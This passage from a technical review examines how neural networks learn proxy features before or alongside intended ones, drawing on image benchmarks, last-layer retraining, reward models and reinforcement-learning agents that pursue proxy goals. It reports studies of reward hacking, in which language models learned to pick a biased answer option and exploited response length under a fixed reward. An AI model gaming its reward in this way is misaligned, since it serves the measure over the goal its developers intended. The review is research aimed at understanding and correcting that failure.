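Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute much of the preference for simple functions to the ReLU activation. To test alternatives, they let the activation function take almost any shape by joining about 50 adjustable points with straight lines. Their method has two loops:

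1. The inner loop trains a network from new random weights while keeping the activation function fixed.
2. The outer loop adjusts the activation function to reduce the network's error on held-out data.

For image classification, the best learned activation functions did barely better than ReLU, and those that started as a ReLU came to resemble GELU, a smooth version of it. The gains were larger when the network had to output the class number as a quantity, a task in which the correct output has many abrupt changes. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy on this task rose from 42.9% to 54.1%. Learned functions also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 datasets of tables, and helped a network learn modular addition about 10 times faster. On the class-number task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, measured by how much the output varied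 along straight lines between training examples. ReLU's bias towards simple functions was therefore a handicap on that task.

They also trained fully connected networks on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph images. With ReLU, the networks again ignored the photographs, and accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs raised that accuracy, and one tuned for digits shifted reliance towards the digits. The training images and the optimiser were the same, so the preference for digits doesn't come from gradient descent alone.

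The outer loop needed held-out images in which the digit was random, so this is not a practical way to remove an unknown proxy. The network also remained less accurate on photographs than one trained on photographs alone. With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the better result depended on stopping early.

### What survives a change of method

The strict sequence from strong features to weak ones is the least robust part of the learning order, and spectral descent removes it in linear networks. The pixel experiment also shows that the strongest feature isn't always the simplest, so even SGD doesn't always start with what a person would call the easy cue.

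Reliance on a proxy is harder to remove when no training examples contradict it. Networks trained with Muon ended up favouring the pixel, and those with learned activation functions went back to relying on the digits. When a minority of examples do contradict the proxy, large steps can greatly reduce its influence, although the network probably still learns it first. The training method therefore affects whether a network keeps relying on a proxy, even when it doesn't change the order in which the network learns features.

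None of these experiments measured slowdown, which should also depend on the optimiser. Under gradient descent, the slowdown comes from a smaller gradient toward the intended feature. Spectral descent discards the size of the gradient, so without noise the smaller gradient should have no effect. With noise, the smaller gradient would change sign more often, and the slowdown should return. Spectral descent would also amplify the noise along the 97 irrelevant coordinates of the running example, which could cancel any benefit. Training with Muon at ρ = 0.01 and ρ = ½, with several batch sizes, would test these predictions.

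## Evidence from image and text benchmarks

Benchmarks built from real photographs and sentences are closer to the data people usually train networks on, but nobody can write a formula for whether a photograph shows a bird or whether one sentence contradicts another. Researchers therefore can't compute a feature's degree or leap, and have to infer the order of learning indirectly. They also usually start from a pretrained network, which may already represent the intended feature.

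### Three benchmarks and their proxies

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reported these results for standard training on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces (a dataset called CelebA) and a text benchmark called MultiNLI:

| Benchmark | Task | Proxy | Worst group | Its share of training data | Accuracy on it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 97.3% |
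| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Blond men | 0.9% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words, which often appear in contradictions | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 67.9% | 82.4% |

Waterbirds resembles the running example, since the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. CelebA differs because the rule "women are blond and men are not" is right for only 55% of its training images, which makes ρ about 0.45. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, 44% of those images show women who aren't blond, 14% blond women, 41% men who aren't blond and 1% blond men, so always answering "not blond" would be right 85% of the time.

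On CelebA, the network gets 95.1% of women who aren't blond right, so it doesn't simply equate women with blond hair. Gender still matters, because accuracy is 89.1% on blond women and 47.2% on blond men. But CelebA mainly tests how a network treats a rare label and an even rarer group, so it is a poor test of theories about a proxy that is usually right.

Results for standard training also vary a lot between papers. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Liu and colleagues 72.6%, and Kirichenko and colleagues 74.9%. Tuning explains some of this variation. Liu and colleagues chose their settings to maximise worst-group accuracy, and step size alone can change how much a network relies on a proxy. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

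### Training curves for the bird and the background

The most direct evidence of which feature a network learns first on Waterbirds comes from testing it on the bird and the background separately. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on the whole images. Every few epochs, they tested it on the largest group, landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's output for the background levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird.

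This supports the claim that the network learns the background before the bird, but the curves cover only one majority group, and the images came from the training set. The network might also respond weakly to a bird without a background because such images are unfamiliar, even if it uses the bird in whole images. Testing whether the background delayed learning of the bird would require a second run with ρ = ½.

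Pretraining also makes training curves harder to interpret, because a curve may show when the output starts using each feature rather than when the network learns it. Starting from random weights doesn't solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained this way fail to learn the birds in Waterbirds at all. The dataset is too small to show how a network learns to recognise birds from scratch.

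Fazla and Hashemi also proved a result about order for very wide networks with a fixed kernel. If the proxy has strength β_s and the intended feature has strength β_c, the network initially gets majority examples right and minority examples wrong whenever

β_s(1 − 2ρ) > β_c

At ρ = 0.05, the proxy has to be about 11% stronger. Deng and colleagues' condition for a convolutional network has the same form, but with both strengths cubed.

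### Groups that separate early

Researchers can also look for the proxy's influence in the outputs without cutting up any images. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang and colleagues model each input as an intended feature v_c plus a proxy v_s plus noise. Early in training, a two-layer network is almost linear, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. With two equally common classes, their formulas make the contributions proportional to

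a = ‖v_c‖² for the intended feature

b = (1 − 2ρ)‖v_s‖² for the proxy

If the intended feature contributes a to the network's output and the proxy contributes b, then for a label of +1 the output is a + b on majority examples and a − b on minority examples, apart from noise. The groups become separable once the gap of 2b exceeds the noise, even if a is larger than b. Early separation therefore shows that the network has started using the proxy, but not that it learned the proxy before the intended feature. The stronger claim requires b to exceed a, so that the network gets minority examples wrong.

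Their second theorem is closer to that claim. At the point when the network has learned everything a linear model could, the intended feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples, where R_s and R_c are the noise divided by the size of the proxy and the intended feature, respectively. If the proxy is ten times less noisy by this measure, the limit is 0.14, compared with a label of size 1. But the theorem requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, much like the restriction in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

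The prediction held for a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits in five classes, where colour matched the class on 99.5% of images. Through the second epoch, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour.

Yang and colleagues also found a proxy that nobody had planted. They trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes. By the eighth epoch, its outputs for insects had split into two clusters, one of which contained insects on green leaves. The network also misclassified many frogs as insects, and heat maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions still highlighted the leaves at the end of training. This is evidence that the network started using the leaves early and continued to use them, although it comes from heat maps rather than from changing the leaves and observing the output.

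### The layer at which an example is settled

**Prediction depth** measures how many layers a network needs to classify an example. Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, used it as follows:

1. Pass an example through the network and record its activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 29 examples with the most similar activations and let their labels vote.
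3. Find the earliest layer from which the vote no longer changes. Its number is the prediction depth.

An example has no prediction depth yet if the votes in the last three layers are close to a tie. The average depth over a dataset roughly measures how difficult the dataset is for a particular network. The average was 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for pictures of clothes, 5.0 for Japanese characters and 6.8 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

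Murali and colleagues then stacked pairs of pictures, with the proxy on top and the intended feature below, and trained a ResNet-18 on them. The two halves always agreed in training, so ρ was zero. Blanking out the top half showed whether the network could classify the images without the proxy:

| Proxy (depth) | Intended feature (depth) | Accuracy with the proxy blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 99.0% |
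| Digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8%, varying widely between runs |

The network used whichever half was easier, regardless of whether the researchers called it the proxy or the intended feature. This extends Shah and colleagues' result with digits and photographs to other pairs, and provides a way to measure difficulty for features that have no degree.

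Murali and colleagues studied a natural proxy in chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain often means that the patient has it. Their 121-layer network gave a patient with pneumothorax a higher score than a healthy patient 94% of the time if a drain was visible, but only 74% if not.

After one epoch, prediction depths clustered around layers 4, 40 and 88. The clusters at layers 4 and 40 hardly changed after that, while the one at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder examples. Heat maps suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and irrelevant marks. An early-layer cluster appeared within two epochs on every dataset tested, and the researchers recommend treating it as a warning sign when the task is hard even for experts.

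These plots show that the network settles on an answer for some examples before others. They don't directly show which feature it learns first, because an example can also be easy for a legitimate reason, such as an obvious collapsed lung. The votes are also a kind of decoder, so the feature that decides the vote at layer 4 may not determine the final answer.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues studied the features that remain at the end of training. They turned their test for decoded accuracy into a method for correcting a trained network. Both the test and the method refit only the last layer, using held-out examples with every group cut to the same size. The method also adds a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

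The method did about as well as group DRO, which needs to know the group of every training example:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, worst group | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| New last layer, worst group | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO, worst group | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Standard training, average | 98.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| New last layer, average | 94.2% | 91.3% | 82.1% |

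The frozen layers must already have contained most of the information needed to classify the minority examples. So on these benchmarks, standard training fails mainly because the last layer gives the proxy too much weight.

An experiment on variants of Waterbirds supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues trained pretrained networks with the background matching the bird on 50%, 95% or 100% of images, then tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey:

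| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The strength of the proxy greatly changed how much the network used the background, but hardly affected how well it recognised a bird shown on its own. This is evidence against blocking, at least for pretrained networks. It doesn't rule out a slowdown, because the table covers only networks that had finished training.

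They also found that the network's output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background. Qiu and colleagues assumed the same additive form in their argument for persistence. In their formula, the best proxy strength is zero when ρ = ½, so using the proxy has no benefit when the last layer is refitted on balanced data.

Changing only the last layer can be enough to stop a network relying on a proxy, because when two features use mostly separate neurons, a new last layer can ignore one set and keep the other. Qiu and colleagues found this separation in a Waterbirds network, as they had with their stacked pictures. The bird classifier relied on 135 neurons and the background classifier on 72, with only 6 in common. Removing the shared neurons reduced the bird classifier's correlation with the correct answer only from 0.83 to 0.78. On CelebA, the hair classifier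 relied on 149 neurons and the gender classifier on 134, with 12 in common.

In the artificial tasks, refitting the last layer on the original biased data also helped, though much less than refitting it on balanced data. In the parity task, with a strong penalty on large weights, the average weight on intended-feature neurons rose from 1.6 times to 3.6 times the average weight on proxy neurons.

Retraining the last layer can't add features that the rest of the network lacks. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. A network trained entirely on the images with altered textures reached 81%.

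Networks are also harder to correct when there are two proxies. In the UrbanCars benchmark, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. Yang and colleagues found that refitting the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of only 44.5%, compared with 75.2% for group DRO. They refitted it on training images rather than held-out ones, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found works less well, so the comparison probably understates how well refitting can work. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested refitting on medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the network susceptible to proxies.

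### Methods that assume the proxy comes first

If a network learns the proxy first, its early mistakes should reveal the minority examples. Several methods use this idea to find those examples without group labels, so their successes and failures are indirect evidence about which feature networks learn first.

**Just Train Twice** has three steps:

1. Train a network for a limited number of epochs.
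2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on the full dataset, with many copies of each listed example.

Liu and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on Waterbirds, 81.1% on CelebA and 72.6% on MultiNLI. Across these and a toxic-comment benchmark, their method closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO.

The list of mistakes was less clean than the idea suggests. Combining the figures that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds with the group sizes gives approximately:

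| Group | Training images | Images on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues give the same sizes but appear to have swapped the two kinds of bird.) More than half of the listed images show waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds, which make up 23% of the images. When they removed these images from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. On CelebA, about three-quarters of the misclassified images showed blond women. The method therefore works partly by correcting for a rare label, so its success is only weak evidence that the network learned the proxy first.

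The method also needs some group labels to decide when to stop training the first network and how many copies to make. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, just 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9%.

**SPARE**, the method that Yang and colleagues based on their theorem, uses the network's outputs rather than its mistakes. It trains a network for one or two epochs and then, within each class, groups the examples into clusters with similar outputs. In the main training run, it samples examples from small clusters more often. Yang and colleagues reported these worst-group accuracies:

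| Benchmark | Standard training | Just Train Twice | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

Just Train Twice needs the proxy to outweigh the intended feature for a while (b > a in the earlier notation), whereas SPARE needs only a visible gap between the groups. That may be one reason for SPARE's better results, but its sampling rule mattered more. On Waterbirds, using SPARE's groups with Just Train Twice's copying step gave 86.2%, so better groups account for about 3 points of the improvement and better sampling for about 5.

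On the ImageNet subset with the green leaves, SPARE raised accuracy on the frog minority from 80.8% to 92.3%. These figures are consistent with a test group of only 26 frogs, in which case the gain would be three more frog images classified correctly.

Qiu and colleagues tried both methods on their two harder tasks, the staircases of degrees 14 and 10 and the stacked photographs of animals and vehicles, where networks don't clearly learn the proxy first. After each epoch of training the first network, they used each method to guess which examples were in the minority. They then computed the **Jaccard score**, the number of examples in both the guessed and the true minority divided by the number in either. The score never reached 0.5 for either method. Even with the best guess from any epoch, worst-group accuracy after the second round of training was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs,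 no better than before.

The final accuracies are stronger evidence than the Jaccard scores. The list of Waterbirds mistakes above has a Jaccard score of only about 0.31, yet Just Train Twice still worked well there. This is because most of the wrongly chosen images belonged to a class that also needed more weight. In the harder cases, the classes were balanced, so wrongly chosen examples didn't help in this way. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the benchmarks' proxies are much easier to learn than the intended features.

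Newer methods still assume that networks learn the proxy first. Fazla and Hashemi's 2026 method first trains a deliberately biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss. It then freezes that network and adds the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the output of a second network, so that relearning the proxy does little to reduce the second network's loss. The method scores each example's difficulty by its total loss during each network's training, and uses the two scores to choose which examples to keep. Standard training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. If both features develop together, as in the harder staircases, the biased network would learn some of the intended feature too, and the two scores would no longer separate the proxy from the intended feature.

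### Language models and reward models

Few studies of language models measure whether a proxy is learned before the intended feature. Biderman and colleagues argue that most research examines finished models rather than their training. Among the exceptions they cite, Saphra and Lopez found that a language model's representations of syntax develop before those of meaning. Qin and colleagues found that the mix of training sentences determines whether a model learns a hierarchical rule of grammar or a surface shortcut. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that a smooth overall loss can hide sudden gains in particular skills. An ordinary loss curve is therefore unlikely to show when a model learns a shortcut.

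*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) tracked a proxy over time. The study used rewards to train language models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answers were biased towards option A. It tested each checkpoint on questions without this bias and recorded the first at which a model chose A at least 75% of the time. Susceptible models shifted towards A quickly, but the timing varied widely between models and between repeated runs.

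Many of the models also became less accurate on unbiased questions. They could probably already do some maths before this training began, so they would have learned the proxy after the intended behaviour, which it then partly displaced. This reverses the usual order, and it could be common when people fine-tune a capable model on a narrow task.

Proxies also matter in **reward models**, which score a language model's responses. Developers use these scores to train the language model. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and the preferred response is often longer or better formatted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between length and score in finished reward models. These correlations don't show when the bias appeared, and they may be partly legitimate if longer answers are sometimes better.

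Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measured bias toward features such as formatting and wordiness during training. They edited each preferred response to remove these features while keeping its content, then recorded how much the edit changed its lead over the rejected response and whether it reversed the ranking. They gave less weight in training to pairs that were sensitive to these edits.

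The timing of the measurement made a large difference. On the hardest part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, a reward model with 4 billion parameters scored:

| When sensitivity was measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (standard training) | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly, at the longest interval tested | 44.1% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% |

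Sensitivity to these cues before training poorly predicted which pairs would later encourage shortcuts, so the model's reliance on the cues must change as it learns. The standard model scored 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that style often favoured the wrong response, as a proxy does on minority examples. DynaCF raised this model's score only to chance, but raised a larger model's from 49.8% to 54.4%.

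Just Train Twice reported the opposite result about timing. On Waterbirds, updating the list of mistakes every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when updating it every 50. This is probably because mistakes identify minority examples only while the network depends on the proxy, and the second round of training is meant to end that dependence. Editing a response measures the dependence directly, so it remains useful as the model changes.

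A proxy in a reward model can also affect the language model trained with that reward model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a fixed learned reward with one that kept updating during training. With the fixed reward, average responses grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 1,250 steps, moving far from the lengths of the expert responses. With the updated reward, they grew only from 553 to 648. The growth under the fixed reward shows that the language model increasingly exploited length, but it doesn't show whether the reward model had learned length before quality.

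Researchers could test whether a reward model learns length before quality by evaluating it at regular checkpoints on two sets of response pairs, one with equally long responses that differ in quality and the other with equally good responses that differ in length. Comparing it with a second reward model, trained on preferences in which length was unrelated to quality, would show whether length had delayed the learning of quality. The studies above track the proxy or its effects, but they don't include this comparison.

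## Reinforcement learning agents that learn a proxy goal

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards instead of labels. Its **policy** is a network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the **return**, the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A typical proxy goal is to go to the place where the reward usually appears. Most experiments on proxy goals test only the trained agent, so they are mainly evidence about whether a proxy goal persists to the end of training, rather than whether the agent learned it first.

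### CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right end of every training level, next to a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

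The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from misgeneralization, in which it missed the coin but still reached the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made misgeneralization far less common, and larger shares reduced it further. This is better than the image benchmarks would suggest. On Waterbirds, where ρ is 5%, standard networks still misclassify at least a quarter of their worst group.

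An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agents trained with no randomly placed coins misgeneralized less often than would be expected from this baseline if they ignored the coin, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) replicated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different baseline. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, while a scripted policy that always moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point gap is too large to be chance with that many levels, but the researchers attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A score near 60% could therefore be mistaken for partial success, although the agent collected almost all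 of those coins by accident. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

They also report a remedy. A proprietary algorithm uses unrewarded images from the new levels to produce two possible reward functions. After a person chose one, further training on it raised the score to 71.70%. An agent that maximised the average of the two, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. These scores suggest that the original reward data were enough for the algorithm to identify both goals as possibilities, although outsiders can't examine how it did so.

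### Whether the network represents the coin

The agent might represent the coin but give it no weight, or it might not represent coins at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for the second possibility in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins, then let the first agent hand control to the expert for one step at a time.

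An agent that handed over control whenever its action probabilities were uncertain usually did so at the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been, and rarely when it met the coin earlier in the level. Handing over control at random moments worked better.

The researchers then trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels to decide when to hand over control. One received the raw image, and the other received only the activations from the first agent's second-to-last layer.

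| Controller's input | Steps handed over, coin present | Steps handed over, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second controller tended to hand over control near ledges, where many of the coins lay, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations don't represent the coin.

This evidence is indirect, because the controller learned whatever brought in reward, and ledges may have been easier to use than a faint trace of the coin. A decoder trained to predict whether a coin is present would be a better test. Still, the conclusion fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a decoder could reliably recover a hard feature only when the network was using it. If the conclusion is right, refitting the last layer, which works well on Waterbirds, would not help here.

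Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's **critic**, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Their training algorithm, PPO, trains it alongside the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to respond to the wall, giving the highest value to positions just before it. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

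So the policy had learned "move right" and the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", although both used the same convolutional layers and training data. A better critic might therefore not be enough to correct the policy.

### Mazes, gems and keys

The same researchers found proxy goals in three other games. In the first, a mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained the mouse with the cheese placed randomly in a square region around the corner. As the region grew, the mouse did better on fully random mazes, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the cheese was often not in the corner. Heading there still took the mouse in roughly the right direction, though, so the proxy remained useful.

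In the second game, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape always went together in training, so ρ = 0 here.

In the third environment, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys is an easier goal partly because the agent achieves it more often. The classification theories have no counterpart to this advantage, since every example in them comes with a label.

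### Why a proxy-seeking policy can score well

Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalize the problem by defining two kinds of level. A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is **distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount, C. When the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

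Let ρ now stand for the share of distinguishing levels in training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The theorem is that if ρ is no larger than ε, one of the policies that training might stop at is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, this policy loses more than βC in deployment.

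A proxy-seeking policy can lose nothing on non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most ρ. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the allowed shortfall is 2%, the policy is within the limit. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, its average loss there is more than 0.45.

This proves only that a proxy-seeking policy is possible. The intended policy passes the same test, with a higher score. The theorem doesn't establish which policy training finds, whether the agent learns the proxy first, or how long the agent would keep pursuing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model any tendency of the network to learn one policy over another. The tolerance ε is also an abstraction that nobody sets directly, though longer training should reduce it.

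### Minimax regret

A policy's **regret** in a given level is the best achievable return minus the policy's own. Standard training in effect minimises average regret over a fixed mix of levels. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst regret an adversary could cause by choosing the mix. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, and so loses the full return of 1 in the 1% of levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Its average regret is 0.01, but an adversary who chooses only those levels raises it to 1.

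They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels. When the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε whichever levels the adversary chooses. The guarantee holds even if the original training mix contained no distinguishing levels, provided the adversary can produce them and their reward is correct. It weakens if the agent can see only part of the level.

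Minimising the worst regret is different from maximising the worst return. An adversary that minimises return can pick levels where the cheese is walled off, and the agent learns nothing from those. In experiments with such an adversary, these levels made up about 80% of its collection at most settings, and the agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

To test regret-based training, they built gridworld versions of the two mazes and of the keys game. The baseline was ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels:

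| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on levels that didn't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and they skilfully pursued the proxy on the others, so they were capable but had learned the wrong goal. The thresholds also show that the 2% from CoinRun doesn't apply generally.

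The regret-based methods keep 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and train on those. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small edits to these levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels. When ACCEL had the exact regret of each level, it generalised correctly in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

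In practice, the best achievable return is usually unknown, so the more realistic version estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated regret in the levels that mattered. An adversary can also replay only levels it has already encountered, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the edits could do this, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at ρ = 0.

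Two further experiments connect these results with the theories of feature learning. In the first, agents trained for longer on Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained the ordinary way gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps. So the proxy was temporary in some runs, and it lasted longer when fewer levels contradicted it. The crossing time in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model lengthens in the same way.

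The second experiment changed how the game encodes the dish. The agent sees a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. In the main runs, six identical grids marked the dish. With only one dish grid, every method was fairly robust, even at small ρ. Adding copies of that grid made ordinary training much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

The dish and the cheese are equally complex, so neither degree nor leap predicts a preference between them, but the eigenvalue theory does. Six copies of an input affect a linear layer about as much as one copy scaled by √6, which has 6 times the variance. This is probably the clearest case of availability in an agent, because the researchers changed the proxy's prominence while keeping its usefulness constant.

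### A mouse that learns the corner before the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked the order of learning. They simplified Cheese in the Corner by removing the inner walls, which left an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount γ for each step after the first. In a share ρ of levels, the cheese is in a random square. In the rest, it is in the top left corner. (They write α for this share. A random square is occasionally the corner, so the true share of distinguishing levels is slightly lower.)

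They trained a 15-layer convolutional network with REINFORCE, the basic **policy gradient** algorithm, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. With only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, they could compute the policy's regret exactly at any point. In a typical run, the regret fell in steps, with long plateaus between them:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it observes.
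2. It takes a shortest path to the top left corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if it can.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

This is direct evidence that the agent learns the proxy first, since the mouse goes to the corner before it learns to go to the cheese in general. But by the time the mouse reliably took the shortest route to the corner in the second stage, it already used the cheese's position. The researchers had also defined a stage in which the mouse heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, but training did not settle there. Counting squares shows that the second-stage policy reaches the cheese in 29% of the levels where the cheese is placed at random, and fails in the other 71% because the cheese is below or to the right of the mouse.

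Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 settings. The first stage always began early. The time from there to the second stage depended on both the discount and ρ. They fitted it with the formula −180 + 688ρ + 15.1/(1 − γ), which was never off by more than about 9%. In gradient steps, this gives:

| ρ | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 600 | 850 | 1,600 |
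| 0.5 | 670 | 920 | 1,670 |
| 0.6 | 740 | 990 | Stage skipped |
| 0.7 | 800 | 1,060, or stage skipped | Stage skipped |

The discount factor γ matters because the first-stage mouse wastes steps bumping into walls. A wasted step reduces the return by 3% at γ = 0.97 but by only 1% at γ = 0.99, so a direct route gains less at the higher γ. At the largest values of ρ and γ, the mouse went straight from the first stage to the third.

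The effect of ρ is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues argue that more random levels should increase the incentive to leave the first stage, but in their fit, more random levels delay the move to the second stage.

The values of ρ are not directly comparable with the lower values for classifiers. With two labels, a proxy is useless at ρ = ½. Here, the corner is still by far the best single guess at ρ = 0.6, because the cheese is there 40% of the time, while every other square has a chance of about 0.5%.

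Whether learning to go to the corner first delays learning to find the cheese remains untested. A test would need a control run at ρ = 1, where the corner is no more likely than any other square to contain the cheese, but the highest of the 12 settings tested is 0.7. The researchers expect a mouse trained at ρ = 1 to skip the corner stages, but skipping them wouldn't establish whether it learns to find the cheese any sooner.

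### Regret against complexity

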